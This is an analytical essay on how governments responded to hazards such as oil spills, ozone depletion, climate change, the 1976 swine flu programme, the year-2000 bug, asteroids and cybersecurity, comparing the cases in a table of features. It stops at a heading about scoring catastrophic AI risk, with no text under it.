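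| Limit on a tanker owner's liability | $150 per gross ton in existing law | $1,200 per gross ton |
| State liability laws | Overridden in most House bills, left alone in a 1986 Senate bill | Left alone |
| National plan for responding to spills | Required since 1970 | Extended to worst-case spills |
| Double hulls for tankers | Disputed for years, outside the compensation bills | Required for new tankers, with older ones phased out |

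The act was revolutionary as law, as Donaldson (1992) argues in *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, but most of its financial rules had been proposed at least a decade earlier, and the Exxon Valdez spill mainly raised the amounts. For a ship of the Exxon Valdez's size, about 95,000 gross tons, the liability limit rose from about $14 million to about $114 million. The new limit does not apply if the spiller was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules.

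Prevention entered the bill later. In June 1989 Jones's committee was still working on compensation and liability. He and other Democratic leaders then decided to combine the bill with measures to prevent and respond to spills. Oil companies had long claimed that double hulls would not work, but the Coast Guard estimated that a double hull would have reduced the Exxon Valdez spill by up to 60%, according to Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*. NOAA notes that the act also reopened an oil-spill research centre that the government had closed shortly before the disaster.

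The bill's supporters still needed help. The Texas Observer (1990) reported in June that negotiators were stuck on double hulls and state law, while another tanker, the Mega Borg, burned off the coast of Texas. Several other spills had kept the subject in the news since the previous summer. George Mitchell, who had sponsored the Senate's 1986 bill, was now the Senate majority leader. Kurtz (2004), in *Coastal Oil Pollution*, concludes that crises can be instrumental in changing policy, but only in combination with other factors like these. Matejova, in *Silver Linings*, thinks that scholars generally give disasters too little credit. The history of this bill suggests that both are right. Much of the act's content came from fourteen years of earlier work, but that work had produced no comprehensive law until the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and double hulls got into the act only afterwards.

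Eisner reports that oil spills in American waters averaged 11.86 million gallons a year from 1973 to 1990 and 1.9 million from 1991 to 2009, a fall of 84%. Cohen, in *Oil Spills*, also credits the new rules with reducing the number of spills. But large tanker spills had been falling worldwide since the 1970s, so the act does not explain the whole decline. Double hulls cannot explain the early part of it either, because owners were still replacing single-hulled tankers from the 1970s when the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* appeared in 1998. Double hulls were the best-known measure prompted by the spill, but the economists R. Scott Brown and Ian Savage argued in *The economics of double-hulled tankers* (1996) that they would probably cost more than the damage they prevented, which would make them one of the worst-targeted measures as well.

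Eisner's figures stop just before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, when an oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and released about 134 million gallons, more than 60% of the total for 1973 to 1990. The 1990 act had concentrated on tankers. After the blowout, officials split up the agency that regulated offshore drilling and tightened some of its rules. The House voted to remove the limit on damages for offshore wells, but the Senate never voted on the bill. A much larger and deadlier spill than the one in 1989 therefore led to less legislation. One plausible reason is that by 1989, years of negotiation had narrowed the dispute to a few points, whereas in 2010 most of the bargaining still had to be done. Congress had also become far more partisan.

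### Can investigators learn from rare disasters?

The main practical recommendation in *Policy Shock* is that governments should have permanent expert agencies to investigate crises. A commission appointed after a disaster has to hire its staff and usually disbands once it has reported, but Balleisen notes that reform often takes a decade or more. Members of the presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon had to set up a private group to check whether anyone was following their advice, and in 2012 they gave Congress a grade of D.

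The usual model is America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but has no power to write rules. This separation helps keep regulators from avoiding blame. In *The Case For A National Cybersecurity Safety Board*, a 2021 talk at the Black Hat computer security conference, former NTSB chair Christopher Hart argues that regulators who investigate accidents in their own industry usually leave their own mistakes out of the report. The NTSB sends more of its recommendations to regulators than to anyone else.

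Copying the transport board does not always work. Congress created a similar board for chemical accidents in 1990, and Bennear (2014), in *Role of Independent Investigatory Agencies in Crises*, asks why it faltered while the transport board succeeded. Part of the reason is institutional, since the chemical board has had roughly a tenth of the money and a history of internal disputes. But the hazards also differ. The transport board investigates more than a thousand aviation accidents a year. Many involve aircraft of the same model, so what investigators learn from one crash applies to every other aircraft of that type, whereas chemical plants vary much more.

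The main weakness of the institutional explanation is that an institution's ability to learn depends partly on the hazard. Suppose a new rule halves the number of accidents. If there were 100 a year, the drop to about 50 will be clear within a year. If there was one every 50 years on average, the country would need 150 years without an accident before the usual statistical test could rule out that the rule had done nothing. Investigators of rare disasters, or of AI incidents meant to warn of something worse, therefore have to judge a remedy mostly by reasoning about it.

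Institutions can partly get round this by studying near misses. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and misled the operators, who recovered in time. Engineers at the reactor's designer wrote memos warning that the same fault could be far more serious elsewhere, but the warning never reached the operators of Three Mile Island, where a similar valve stuck in 1979 and part of the reactor core melted. The accident was rare, but its early stages had already happened once, and the industry had lacked an organisation to pass the lesson on. American nuclear companies then founded an institute to share reports of such faults.

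Near misses are useful only if the eventual disaster starts the same way. An investigator who studied every small tanker spill in American waters in the 1980s would have learned a lot about hulls, pilots and tired crews, but almost nothing about how to stop a blowout in a well a mile underwater.

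## Whether scientists must agree before effort is well aimed

Officials facing a rare hazard cannot wait for enough disasters to show which remedy works, so they rely on what experts can work out beforehand. The rival explanations differ on whether those experts must agree. If fear drives the public response, expert agreement hardly matters, because people respond to vivid events. Under the economic explanation, a government needs some estimate of the harm to judge whether a remedy is worth its cost. Under the political explanation, opponents will exploit any disagreement, while under the institutional one, a standing expert body can settle it or find a way to act despite it.

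The table divides scientific consensus into four questions. For each of three cases, it shows how far experts had agreed on those questions by the time governments made a major commitment.

| Question | Ozone, September 1987 | Climate, December 2015 | Swine flu, March 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the hazard exist? | Seasonal hole over Antarctica, no clear loss elsewhere | Yes, measured warming | New virus at one army camp, no pandemic |
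| What causes it? | CFCs in theory, but the hole had no agreed cause | Mainly human emissions | A known type of flu virus |
| How large is it? | Conflicting forecasts | Eventual warming uncertain by a factor of three | Private odds of a pandemic from 2% to 20%, severity unknown |
| What would reduce it? | Cutting CFCs, at a disputed cost | Cutting emissions, by disputed means and at a disputed cost | A vaccine, with no agreement on when to use it |

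### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying the effects of NASA rockets, suggested that chlorine in the stratosphere could set off a chain reaction that destroyed ozone for decades. They knew of very little chlorine at that height. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how it could get there. CFCs are so stable that they survive in the lower atmosphere and drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine.

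In 1977, before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer, Congress let the EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm it and endanger health. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate but set no limits on CFCs. That year British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station was falling each spring to about 40% below its level in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish such a strange result. American and Japanese satellites had missed the drop because their operators had programmed the computers to discard readings far below what the models predicted.

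The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. In his US Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) lists what was still uncertain when he and the other negotiators finished. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. The models predicted no worldwide loss for at least another twenty years at existing levels of emissions. The few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed it falling. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly, since it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause.

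About two weeks after the signing, an Antarctic expedition reported high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe and much of Asia between 1969 and 1986. Benedick says the panel's report put the role of CFCs beyond dispute, while Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, says it established the decline but left the causes open. On either reading, governments signed before they had the best evidence.

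That evidence also showed that the treaty was too weak. Chlorine in the atmosphere had reached three parts per billion and was rising, and it had to fall back to two before the Antarctic ozone could recover. Halving the use of CFCs could not bring it down, because they last so long. Suppose the air holds 20 years' worth of a gas's factory emissions, and 1% of the gas breaks down each year. The air then loses a fifth of a year's emissions annually. If factories halve their output, they still add half a year's emissions at the old rate, so the total keeps growing.

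Governments tightened the treaty repeatedly during the 1990s, and the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90. They could keep moving in the same direction because the original remedy had no serious rival. Grundmann points out that the only options from the start were to wait or to restrict the chemicals. European governments claimed that substitutes did not exist or cost too much, but that was an argument about price. The nearest thing to another remedy was a suggestion from officials in Reagan's administration that people wear hats and sunglasses, which Congress and the press ridiculed.

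Thirteen years still passed between the hypothesis and the treaty. Gibson (2015) quotes a participant who thought policy had kept up reasonably well with the science but knew that Rowland considered it very slow.

### Climate: agreement on the cause

Climate scientists now agree on the cause of warming much more firmly than ozone scientists agreed on the cause of the Antarctic hole in 1987. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the research. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC said that the warming so far might still be natural. In 1995 it found "a discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2001 it said that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it raised this to very likely. By 2013 it was at least 95% confident that humans had caused most of the warming, and in 2021 it called human influence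 unequivocal.

Agreement on the size of the problem came more slowly. Scientists usually express that size as climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 1979 an American expert panel estimated it at 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and in 2013 the IPCC gave the same range. Grundmann wrote in 2018 that the problem could look minimal or catastrophic, depending on which value one assumed. That has been less true since 2021, when the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C.

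Even a precise figure for warming would not settle how much to spend on preventing it. The American government put the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at roughly $50 under President Obama, less than $10 in President Trump's first term and $190 in 2023. Much of the difference came from how heavily analysts discounted future damage and whether they counted damage outside the United States, and better measurements of the atmosphere cannot determine either choice.

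There is also less agreement on what to do. Grundmann lists twelve proposals, including nuclear power, carbon taxes, vegetarian diets, limits on population growth and the abolition of capitalism. The list overstates the disagreement, since few climate researchers want to abolish capitalism and some of the proposals are compatible, such as taxing carbon and building reactors. Scientists broadly agree that warming will stop only when net carbon dioxide emissions fall to about zero, and more than 3,500 American economists signed a statement in 2019 supporting a carbon tax. But agreeing that emissions must fall does not settle which to cut first or who should pay.

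Remedies can also work against each other. Germany subsidised wind and solar power while closing its nuclear plants, the last of them in 2023, although reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide and the country was still burning coal. Germans who feared a nuclear accident had a reason to want the plants closed, but the closures offset some of the emissions cuts from wind and solar.

### Swine flu: agreement on a possibility

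In January 1976 flu broke out at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, and a recruit who had refused to go to hospital died after an overnight hike. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, found that he and three others had swine flu. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg's official review of what followed, reports that investigators eventually found 13 sick men and signs of infection in up to 500 recruits. By March nobody had found the virus spreading between people anywhere else.

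The government's advisers on vaccines met on 10 March. They agreed that a pandemic was possible and that people under 50 had no natural protection. Most seem to have privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but they did not compare estimates. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of using it. A New York Times reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered.

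Manufacturers needed a quick decision about production because they grew the vaccine in eggs and would need new supplies, but the decision about injections could have waited. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, combined the two decisions in a memorandum proposing to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. His staff had already rejected storing the vaccine, arguing that an injection takes two weeks to give protection, by which time air travellers could have spread the virus across the country.

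The danger sounded more certain as the proposal moved up through the government. Sencer's memorandum described widespread swine flu as a "strong possibility". After meeting him, David Mathews, the health secretary, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. By contrast, an adviser who saw a 2% chance of a pandemic, and a 2% chance that it would be as deadly as 1918, would have put the chance of a pandemic that deadly at 1 in 2,500.

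On 24 March President Ford asked a group of scientists and health officials to raise their hands if they wanted to go ahead, and all of them did. Alexander was not there, because nobody had proposed inviting him. One expert at the meeting later regretted not saying that the country should wait until it was sure the threat was real. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, and Congress soon provided the $135 million he requested.

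Vaccination began on 1 October, and officials suspended it on 16 December. By then, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine; Sencer and Millar (2006) put the number at 45 million in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. The pandemic never came, but doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) reports 1,098 cases nationwide between October and January, 532 of them in people who had recently been vaccinated.

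Some of those 532 would have fallen ill anyway. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in all, though it notes that later studies have reached conflicting conclusions about the link. NEJM Clinician reports that the risk of a severe case was 4 to 7.8 times normal in the six weeks after vaccination. Studies of later flu vaccines found either no increase or about one extra case per million.

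Neustadt and Fineberg fault the specialists for being too confident in theories based on very little evidence, and officials for deciding more than they had to in March. They also criticise officials for not preparing to change course, not questioning the science and the practical plans closely enough, and handling the press poorly. In *Reflections*, the review's closing chapter, they add that agreement on vaccination could hide deeper disagreements. An expert who expected a mild pandemic and one who feared an unlikely but deadly one could both support it without discussing how far the virus would spread or how many people it would kill.

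Sencer and Millar reply that health officials should err towards overreaction when lives are at stake, and that the programme cost very little compared with a pandemic. They also say the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed its risks if the virus had been spreading. This is a fair defence of making the vaccine, but a weaker defence of giving it to people before a second outbreak.

A rough calculation shows why the advisers needed to compare their odds. At one extra case per 100,000, vaccinating 213 million people would cause about 2,130 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Waiting for a second outbreak would avoid these cases if no pandemic came, but would make more people seriously ill with flu if one did. If the chance of a pandemic was 20% and all serious illnesses count equally, waiting would be better only if the delay would cause fewer than about 8,500 serious flu cases in a pandemic.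 If the chance was 2%, the limit would be about 104,000. Nobody knew about this risk in March, but any drawback of vaccinating early makes the choice depend on the odds in the same way.

### Consensus as an answer to organised doubt

People who want experts to agree before governments act are often thinking of industry resistance. Legislators and journalists cannot judge atmospheric chemistry for themselves, so a company that wants delay only has to show them that scientists disagree. Benedick says that some governments used uncertainty as an excuse to delay decisions. European governments relied heavily on the claims of their chemical companies, and American negotiators once found an official European instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC maker. Benedick calls international scientific consensus "essential" to the treaty, and gives much of the credit to an assessment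 that about 150 scientists from several countries worked on for more than a year.

Benedick also says that the case for controls rested on unproven theories. The two statements are consistent if the consensus was that everyone should work from the same data and take the danger seriously. An American coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls on that basis in September 1986, a year before the treaty, though its members also had commercial reasons. The ozone case therefore supports Grundmann's claim in *Ozone and climate* that governments can pursue ambitious goals without a scientific consensus, at least if consensus means agreement on the cause and size of the damage.

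The IPCC made it much harder to deny the cause of global warming, but resistance continued. The 1997 advertisements against the Kyoto Protocol, for example, mostly attacked the remedy. Once scientists have settled one question, opponents can move to another that is still open. Governments might have done even less without the IPCC, so agreement on the cause may still have helped.

In the swine flu case, the desire for a united front did harm. White House staff invited Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, rival developers of polio vaccines, because support from two men who rarely agreed would look convincing. A show of hands hid doubts about the programme from President Ford. On the evening of his announcement, CBS reported that some doctors thought the programme premature but were afraid to say so publicly. Some of its journalists concluded that the programme was political.

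### Scheduled review in place of certainty

The Montreal Protocol allowed governments to act without agreeing how bad the damage would be. They promised to reassess its limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from independent expert panels. Governments that doubted the worst forecasts could therefore accept modest cuts, and those that believed them could expect another chance to argue for more. The panels covered technology and costs as well as atmospheric science, so members also learned which further cuts had become practical.

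Officials reconsidered the swine flu programme in June and July 1976, but they had no agreed test for changing it. Ford had justified the programme by saying that a pandemic was possible, and in July it was still possible. In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, recommended formal re-evaluations at fixed points. *Reflections* argues that officials should also write down their assumptions and what evidence would change the plan. They could have made the vaccine at once but used it only after a second outbreak of a given size. Leading sceptics later claimed that, if the vaccine was already available, vaccination could have been planned and carried out within two months of such an outbreak.

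Acting early is also safer when a government can reverse its decision. If CFCs had turned out to be harmless, governments could have lifted the limits and lost some money, but nobody could undo an injection that had already been given.

Climate negotiators have copied regular review with much less success. Under the Paris Agreement, countries submit new plans every five years, but each country chooses its own target. Stanley (2022), in *Climate protection à la carte*, applied the percentage cuts required by the ozone treaty to greenhouse gases. In most of his scenarios, emissions came close to net zero by 2022. The calculation shows how much weaker the climate commitments were, but not whether governments could have made such cuts at an acceptable cost, and reviews can achieve little unless such cuts are possible.

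A review can also come too late. Chlorine over Antarctica tripled from its natural level with no visible effect on ozone, which then collapsed once the concentration passed about two parts per billion. Anyone who waited for ozone to fall before acting would have missed the chance to prevent the hole. Governments that use reviews in place of certainty therefore have to track the suspected cause as well as the damage.

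### Which agreement matters most

Agreement on the remedy, including when to use it, seems to matter most for aiming effort well. Disagreement about the size of the ozone problem did little to misdirect effort, because every forecast of damage pointed to the same chemicals. Agreement on a hazard's size matters more when the remedy is harmful or very expensive, because the remedy can then be justified under one estimate but not another. Agreement on the cause narrows the choice of remedies, but for climate change it still left a great many.

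The ozone treaty is good evidence that governments can aim effort well before scientists agree on how large a hazard is, because one clear exception is enough to refute the rule that scientists must agree first. Swine flu is similarly good evidence that agreement on a hazard's existence and on a remedy does not guarantee good decisions. The claim that agreement on the remedy matters most is much less certain. It depends mainly on the contrast between ozone and climate, and the ozone remedy was also far cheaper. The low cost may have produced both the agreement and the success, since people have less reason to dispute a remedy that costs them little.

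## Comparing the cases feature by feature

More cases can help separate the features that occurred together for ozone. Hazards with few visible victims are especially useful, because something else must explain any effort they attracted. The year-2000 computer bug, asteroid impacts and attacks on computer systems are three technical hazards of this kind.

### The year-2000 bug

Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so on 1 January 2000 many computers would have read the year as 1900. Congress held its first hearing on the problem in April 1996. At that time, the estimated cost was $30 billion for the federal government and up to $600 billion worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*. Federal agencies eventually spent about $8 billion. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and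 Campbell, 1999) put total American spending at around $100 billion, or $365 per resident. Estimates of worldwide spending ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion.

The bug had not hurt anybody when this spending began, but everyone knew the deadline. IT Brew's *Why nothing happened during Y2K* (2025) contrasts this advantage with today's threats. Engineers also knew how to fix the bug. They could rewrite years with four digits or have a program read, for example, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. They could then set a computer's clock forward to test the repair.

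Companies also had their own reasons to pay. A bank that could not process payments would lose customers and, in the United States, could expect lawsuits. Brown and Campbell thought public pressure was useful mainly because a failure of electricity or telephones would hurt many people besides the company responsible. Congress helped in 1998 by limiting the liability of companies that shared information about the bug in good faith.

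When the date arrived, very little went wrong. Some credit card companies billed customers twice, some Medicare payments were late, and an American spy satellite system worked poorly for a while. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which had overseen the preparations, concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the money was well spent. The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks most of it was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he points out that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999 and that Italians repaired only critical systems, yet Italy had no serious trouble. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* notes that sceptics made the same point about South Korea and Russia.

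The committee offered several explanations. Countries that started late could copy American tools, and they did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Many set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem. Governments also kept quiet about faults. Officially, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported none, although reliable news services had found many there. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that poorer countries depended less on computers. Quiggin replies that Italy had many computers, and that if copying the Americans at the last minute worked so well, Australia should have done it instead of spending A$12 billion.

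Stephen Horn, who chaired the House inquiry, argued in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) that companies with shareholders had also spent heavily, and that their boards would not have let them squander hundreds of millions of dollars. But Quiggin shows that boards might have allowed it, because a manager who skipped the repairs risked blame and a lawsuit if anything broke, while one who overspent could always say the spending had prevented a disaster.

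Neither side was neutral, since the committee was judging its own work and Quiggin had been calling the scare exaggerated in newspapers since 1998. But the committee's report includes evidence for Quiggin's view. In early 1999 experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, but by the end of the year tests suggested 0.001%, a rate at least 2,000 times lower. Quiggin accepts that a few critical systems did need repair in advance. So the work on banking, power and telephones was probably worthwhile, and much of the rest could have waited until something broke.

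### Asteroids

In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks the size of the Earth. Four years later, after pressure from Congress, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within a decade. It reached the goal around 2011, a few years late. NASA later counted 874 of these asteroids, roughly 95% of the total, with about 50 left to find.

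It made sense to start with the large asteroids. One that size hits the Earth perhaps once in 500,000 years. If it killed a billion people, the average would be 2,000 deaths a year. An asteroid 140 metres across hits about once in 20,000 years, and if it killed 100,000 people, the average would be five deaths a year. The death tolls are guesses, but the large asteroids would remain the greater danger even if the first guess were 100 times too high. The survey's main benefit was reassurance, since none of the large asteroids it found is going to hit the Earth soon. Finding one that was going to hit would not have stopped it, but would have given decades of warning.

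In 2005 Congress set a second goal, to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but it did not fund a suitable telescope. By April 2025 astronomers had found about 45%, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, gave a rounder figure of 40%. The Washington Times (2026) reported her figure along with space officials' warning that there was currently no way to deflect these asteroids. NASA did change the path of a small asteroid in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, but it has no such spacecraft ready.

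The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* estimates that the asteroid search would take about 30 more years at the current rate. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects asteroids by their heat, should finish the search within 10 to 12 years of starting work. The Space Review reports that NASA has to launch the telescope by June 2028 and might manage it in autumn 2027. Budget cuts earlier delayed the launch by two years and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. Even if all goes well, NASA will finish the search, which was due by 2020, in the late 2030s.

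The delay happened despite public support. In a 2023 poll, six in ten Americans called watching for dangerous asteroids a top priority for NASA, while 12% said the same about sending people to the Moon. But politicians can safely ignore this support because hardly anyone bases their vote on asteroid policy. In May 2025, NASA's planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant.

### Cybersecurity

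While companies were finishing their Y2K repairs, the Senate committee asked Congress's auditors, the GAO, what the work could teach the country about deliberate attacks on computers. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1999) found that the danger was growing. One response centre handled 1,334 reported incidents in 1993 and 4,398 in the first half of 1999, and 22 of the largest federal agencies had significant weaknesses. President Clinton had ordered a national plan in May 1998, but officials had not finished it more than a year later.

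The same organisations were therefore protecting the same machines in the same years, quickly against date errors but slowly against attackers. Part of the reason is that a date needed repairing only once, while an attacker blocked at one weakness would look for another. GAO expected security work never to end, because both the technology and the attackers' methods kept changing. Mussington (2002), in *Concepts for Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Protection*, concluded that weaknesses were multiplying much faster than anyone's ability to understand them. Nobody could offer a company full protection at a known price or tell it when the work would be finished.

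The company that has to pay for security also bears only part of the loss from a breach. Suppose a $1 million security system would prevent a breach that costs a company $500,000 and its customers $5 million. Buying the system would save society $4.5 million but leave the company $500,000 worse off. This matters a great deal in the United States, where private owners hold about 85% of critical infrastructure, according to *The Challenge of Protecting Critical Infrastructure* in Issues in Science and Technology. GAO also noted that companies hid breaches to avoid alarming customers, and without good figures nobody could estimate how large the danger was.

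Later breaches led to piecemeal action. Business groups had helped defeat a broader security bill in 2012. In 2017 thieves took the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax, using a flaw that its staff could have fixed two months earlier. In 2021 criminals forced the shutdown of a pipeline that carried much of the fuel for the eastern United States, and within weeks the government required pipeline operators to report attacks. Congress extended the duty to other critical industries in 2022, but in 2025 officials postponed the detailed rules until May 2026. A victim of one of these breaches usually gets a letter and an offer of free credit monitoring, which provides little basis for a public movement.

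### Thirteen responses compared

The table marks each feature yes or no for the period when governments made their main decisions. "Consensus" means that experts broadly agreed the hazard was real and agreed on its cause. "Amount" compares the effort with what the job needed, so a cheap programme can still count as high.

| Case | Dread | Visible victims | Consensus | Available fix | Industry opposition | Activists | Amount | Targeting | Duration |
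|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | High | Good | Lasting |
| Climate | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Medium | Mixed | Lasting |
| AIDS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | High | Mixed | Lasting |
| Lung and liver cancer research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Low | Unclear | Lasting |
| Terrorism after 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | High | Poor | Lasting |
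| COVID-19 vaccines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | High | Good | Until done |
| Pandemic preparedness | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Low | Unclear | Short |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | High | Poor | Short |
| Toxic waste | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | High | Poor | Lasting |
| Tanker spills | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Medium | Mixed | Lasting |
| Year-2000 bug | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | High | Mixed | Until done |
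| Asteroids | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Medium | Good | Lasting |
| Cybersecurity | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Medium | Mixed | Lasting |

Several of the entries for dread could reasonably be different. Ozone depletion counts as dreaded because people gave up spray cans for fear of skin cancer. Few people fear an asteroid impact, even though it would be catastrophic, so asteroids do not count. A minority stored food and water for the year 2000, but most people grew less worried as the date approached. In 1976, officials who remembered the 1918 pandemic were probably more frightened of swine flu than the public was. People strongly dread cancer even when they blame the patient for it.

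The Love Canal families count as visible victims because the public believed they were ill, rightly or not. Storms and heatwaves kill identifiable people, but nobody can easily show that a particular person would have survived if the climate had been cooler. People remember tanker spills for the dead seabirds.

Ozone is marked "no" for consensus because experts disagreed about what was causing the Antarctic hole when governments signed the treaty. Experts also disagreed about whether the chemicals at Love Canal were harming anyone.

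Climate is marked "no" for available fixes because clean energy was expensive in the Kyoto years, though cheap solar panels and batteries would now justify a "yes" for part of the problem. AIDS had no lasting treatment until 1996. Locked cockpit doors were a fix for hijackings but not for terrorism in general. Governments could dig up toxic waste or move people away from it, but nobody knew how much that would cost. There is no single product to buy for pandemic preparedness. For asteroids, the available fix is searching for them, since deflection has been tested only once.

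DuPont had switched to supporting controls before the ozone treaty, although some European producers were still resisting. Terrorism gets a "yes" under activists because the families of September 11 victims campaigned for an official inquiry. Asteroids get a "yes" because of the Planetary Society, which is small but persistent. Charities campaign on lung and liver cancer, but they are weak relative to the number of people these diseases kill.

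Terrorism is rated "poor" for targeting, even without counting the Iraq War, because air marshals received more than 20 times as much money as cockpit doors. The AIDS response included better drugs but also a ban on funding clean needles. The oil-spill law combined sensible liability rules with a double-hull requirement that probably cost more than it saved. Stopping swine flu vaccination early was the right decision, but the program was poorly targeted even given what advisers knew in March 1976, because they could have made the vaccine and waited before using it.

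Six of the eight dreaded hazards got a high amount of effort, compared with one of the other five. That one was the year-2000 bug, where companies were protecting themselves, which none of the six features captures. All three well-targeted responses had an available fix, but so did two of the three poorly targeted ones, so a fix makes it possible for officials to target effort well but doesn't guarantee that they will. Effort lasted in all seven cases with activists and in only two of the six without.

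### Reading the cases in pairs

Counting rows treats very different hazards as equals, so it is safer to compare cases that share as much as possible. Sunstein compared terrorism and climate change, which are a poor pair because they differ in dread, visible victims, available fixes and industry opposition, and because terrorism also had an enemy whom people could hate. Any of these differences might explain why terrorism got more effort. We can learn little about targeting from this pair, because neither response was well aimed.

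Ozone and climate also differ in four features. Agreement about causes cannot explain why efforts on ozone did better, because experts agreed more firmly on the cause of climate change. The availability of a fix and the absence of industry opposition remain plausible explanations, but they are hard to separate, since DuPont stopped resisting when it saw a profit in substitutes. The problems also differed in scale, since a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, while almost everyone burns fossil fuels.

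In the table, AIDS differs from lung and liver cancer only in having strong activists. This makes it the best evidence that a constituency can increase funding, particularly since AIDS patients faced stigma too. But AIDS was also new and infectious and killed mostly young people, and heterosexuals who feared catching it had a selfish reason to support research. The table misses this difference because it scores dread only as yes or no.

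COVID-19 vaccines and pandemic preparedness differ in whether there were visible victims and whether there was a fix to buy. Timing and profit also favoured the vaccines. The year-2000 bug and cybersecurity are a cleaner comparison because the same people dealt with both. They differ in available fixes and industry opposition, but also in whether there was a deadline and whether an intelligent opponent was working against the repair.

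COVID-19 vaccines and swine flu have identical scores on the six features, which makes them the hardest pair for any theory based on those features to explain. The COVID-19 programme saved millions of lives, while the swine flu programme vaccinated people against a pandemic that did not happen. The difference was that COVID-19 was already spreading in 2020, whereas officials in 1976 decided to vaccinate before they knew whether swine flu would spread.

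### How much thirteen cases can show

Six yes-or-no features allow 64 combinations, and these thirteen cases cover only 12 of them. With so few cases, a rule can easily fit by luck. For example, every dreaded hazard with a fix got a high amount of effort. Of the four without a fix, AIDS and toxic waste had activists and got a high amount, while cancer research and pandemic preparedness had no activists and got little. It looks as if frightened people will support a fix if there is one, and otherwise need activists to sustain their support.

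That may be true, but the table is not enough to confirm it. Scoring the four remaining features by coin toss for those four hazards would give each feature a 1 in 16 chance of matching the results perfectly in the expected direction. The chance that at least one would match is about 23%. The risk of a false pattern is higher than that, because anyone filling in the table already knows how each case ended and may lean towards scores that fit the outcome. The cases are also not independent, since climate negotiators copied the ozone treaty and breast cancer campaigners learned from AIDS activists.

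The choice of cases is another problem, because people tend to remember dramatic hazards. Suppose 100 hazards frighten people and only 20 of them lead to a large response. If historians write mainly about those 20, readers will find dread in every case and conclude that it nearly always leads to a large response, when it does so only a fifth of the time. Radon was probably deadlier than toxic waste, but it never caused a famous crisis that could be included in a table. Most of the thirteen cases are also mainly American, so they reveal little about how other political systems would respond to the same hazards.

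Results are also a poor guide to whether a decision was sensible. A precaution against a danger with a 20% chance of happening will look wasted four times out of five, even if it was justified. The historian Zachary Loeb makes a similar point about the year 2000 in KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024), saying that when people do what is needed to prevent a crisis, others often remember it as a joke. Luck can also make a decision look better than it was. If swine flu had spread in the autumn of 1976, President Ford's programme would probably be rated "good" for targeting, and the officials who pushed it through would be praised for their foresight.

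## How catastrophic AI risk scores on the six features

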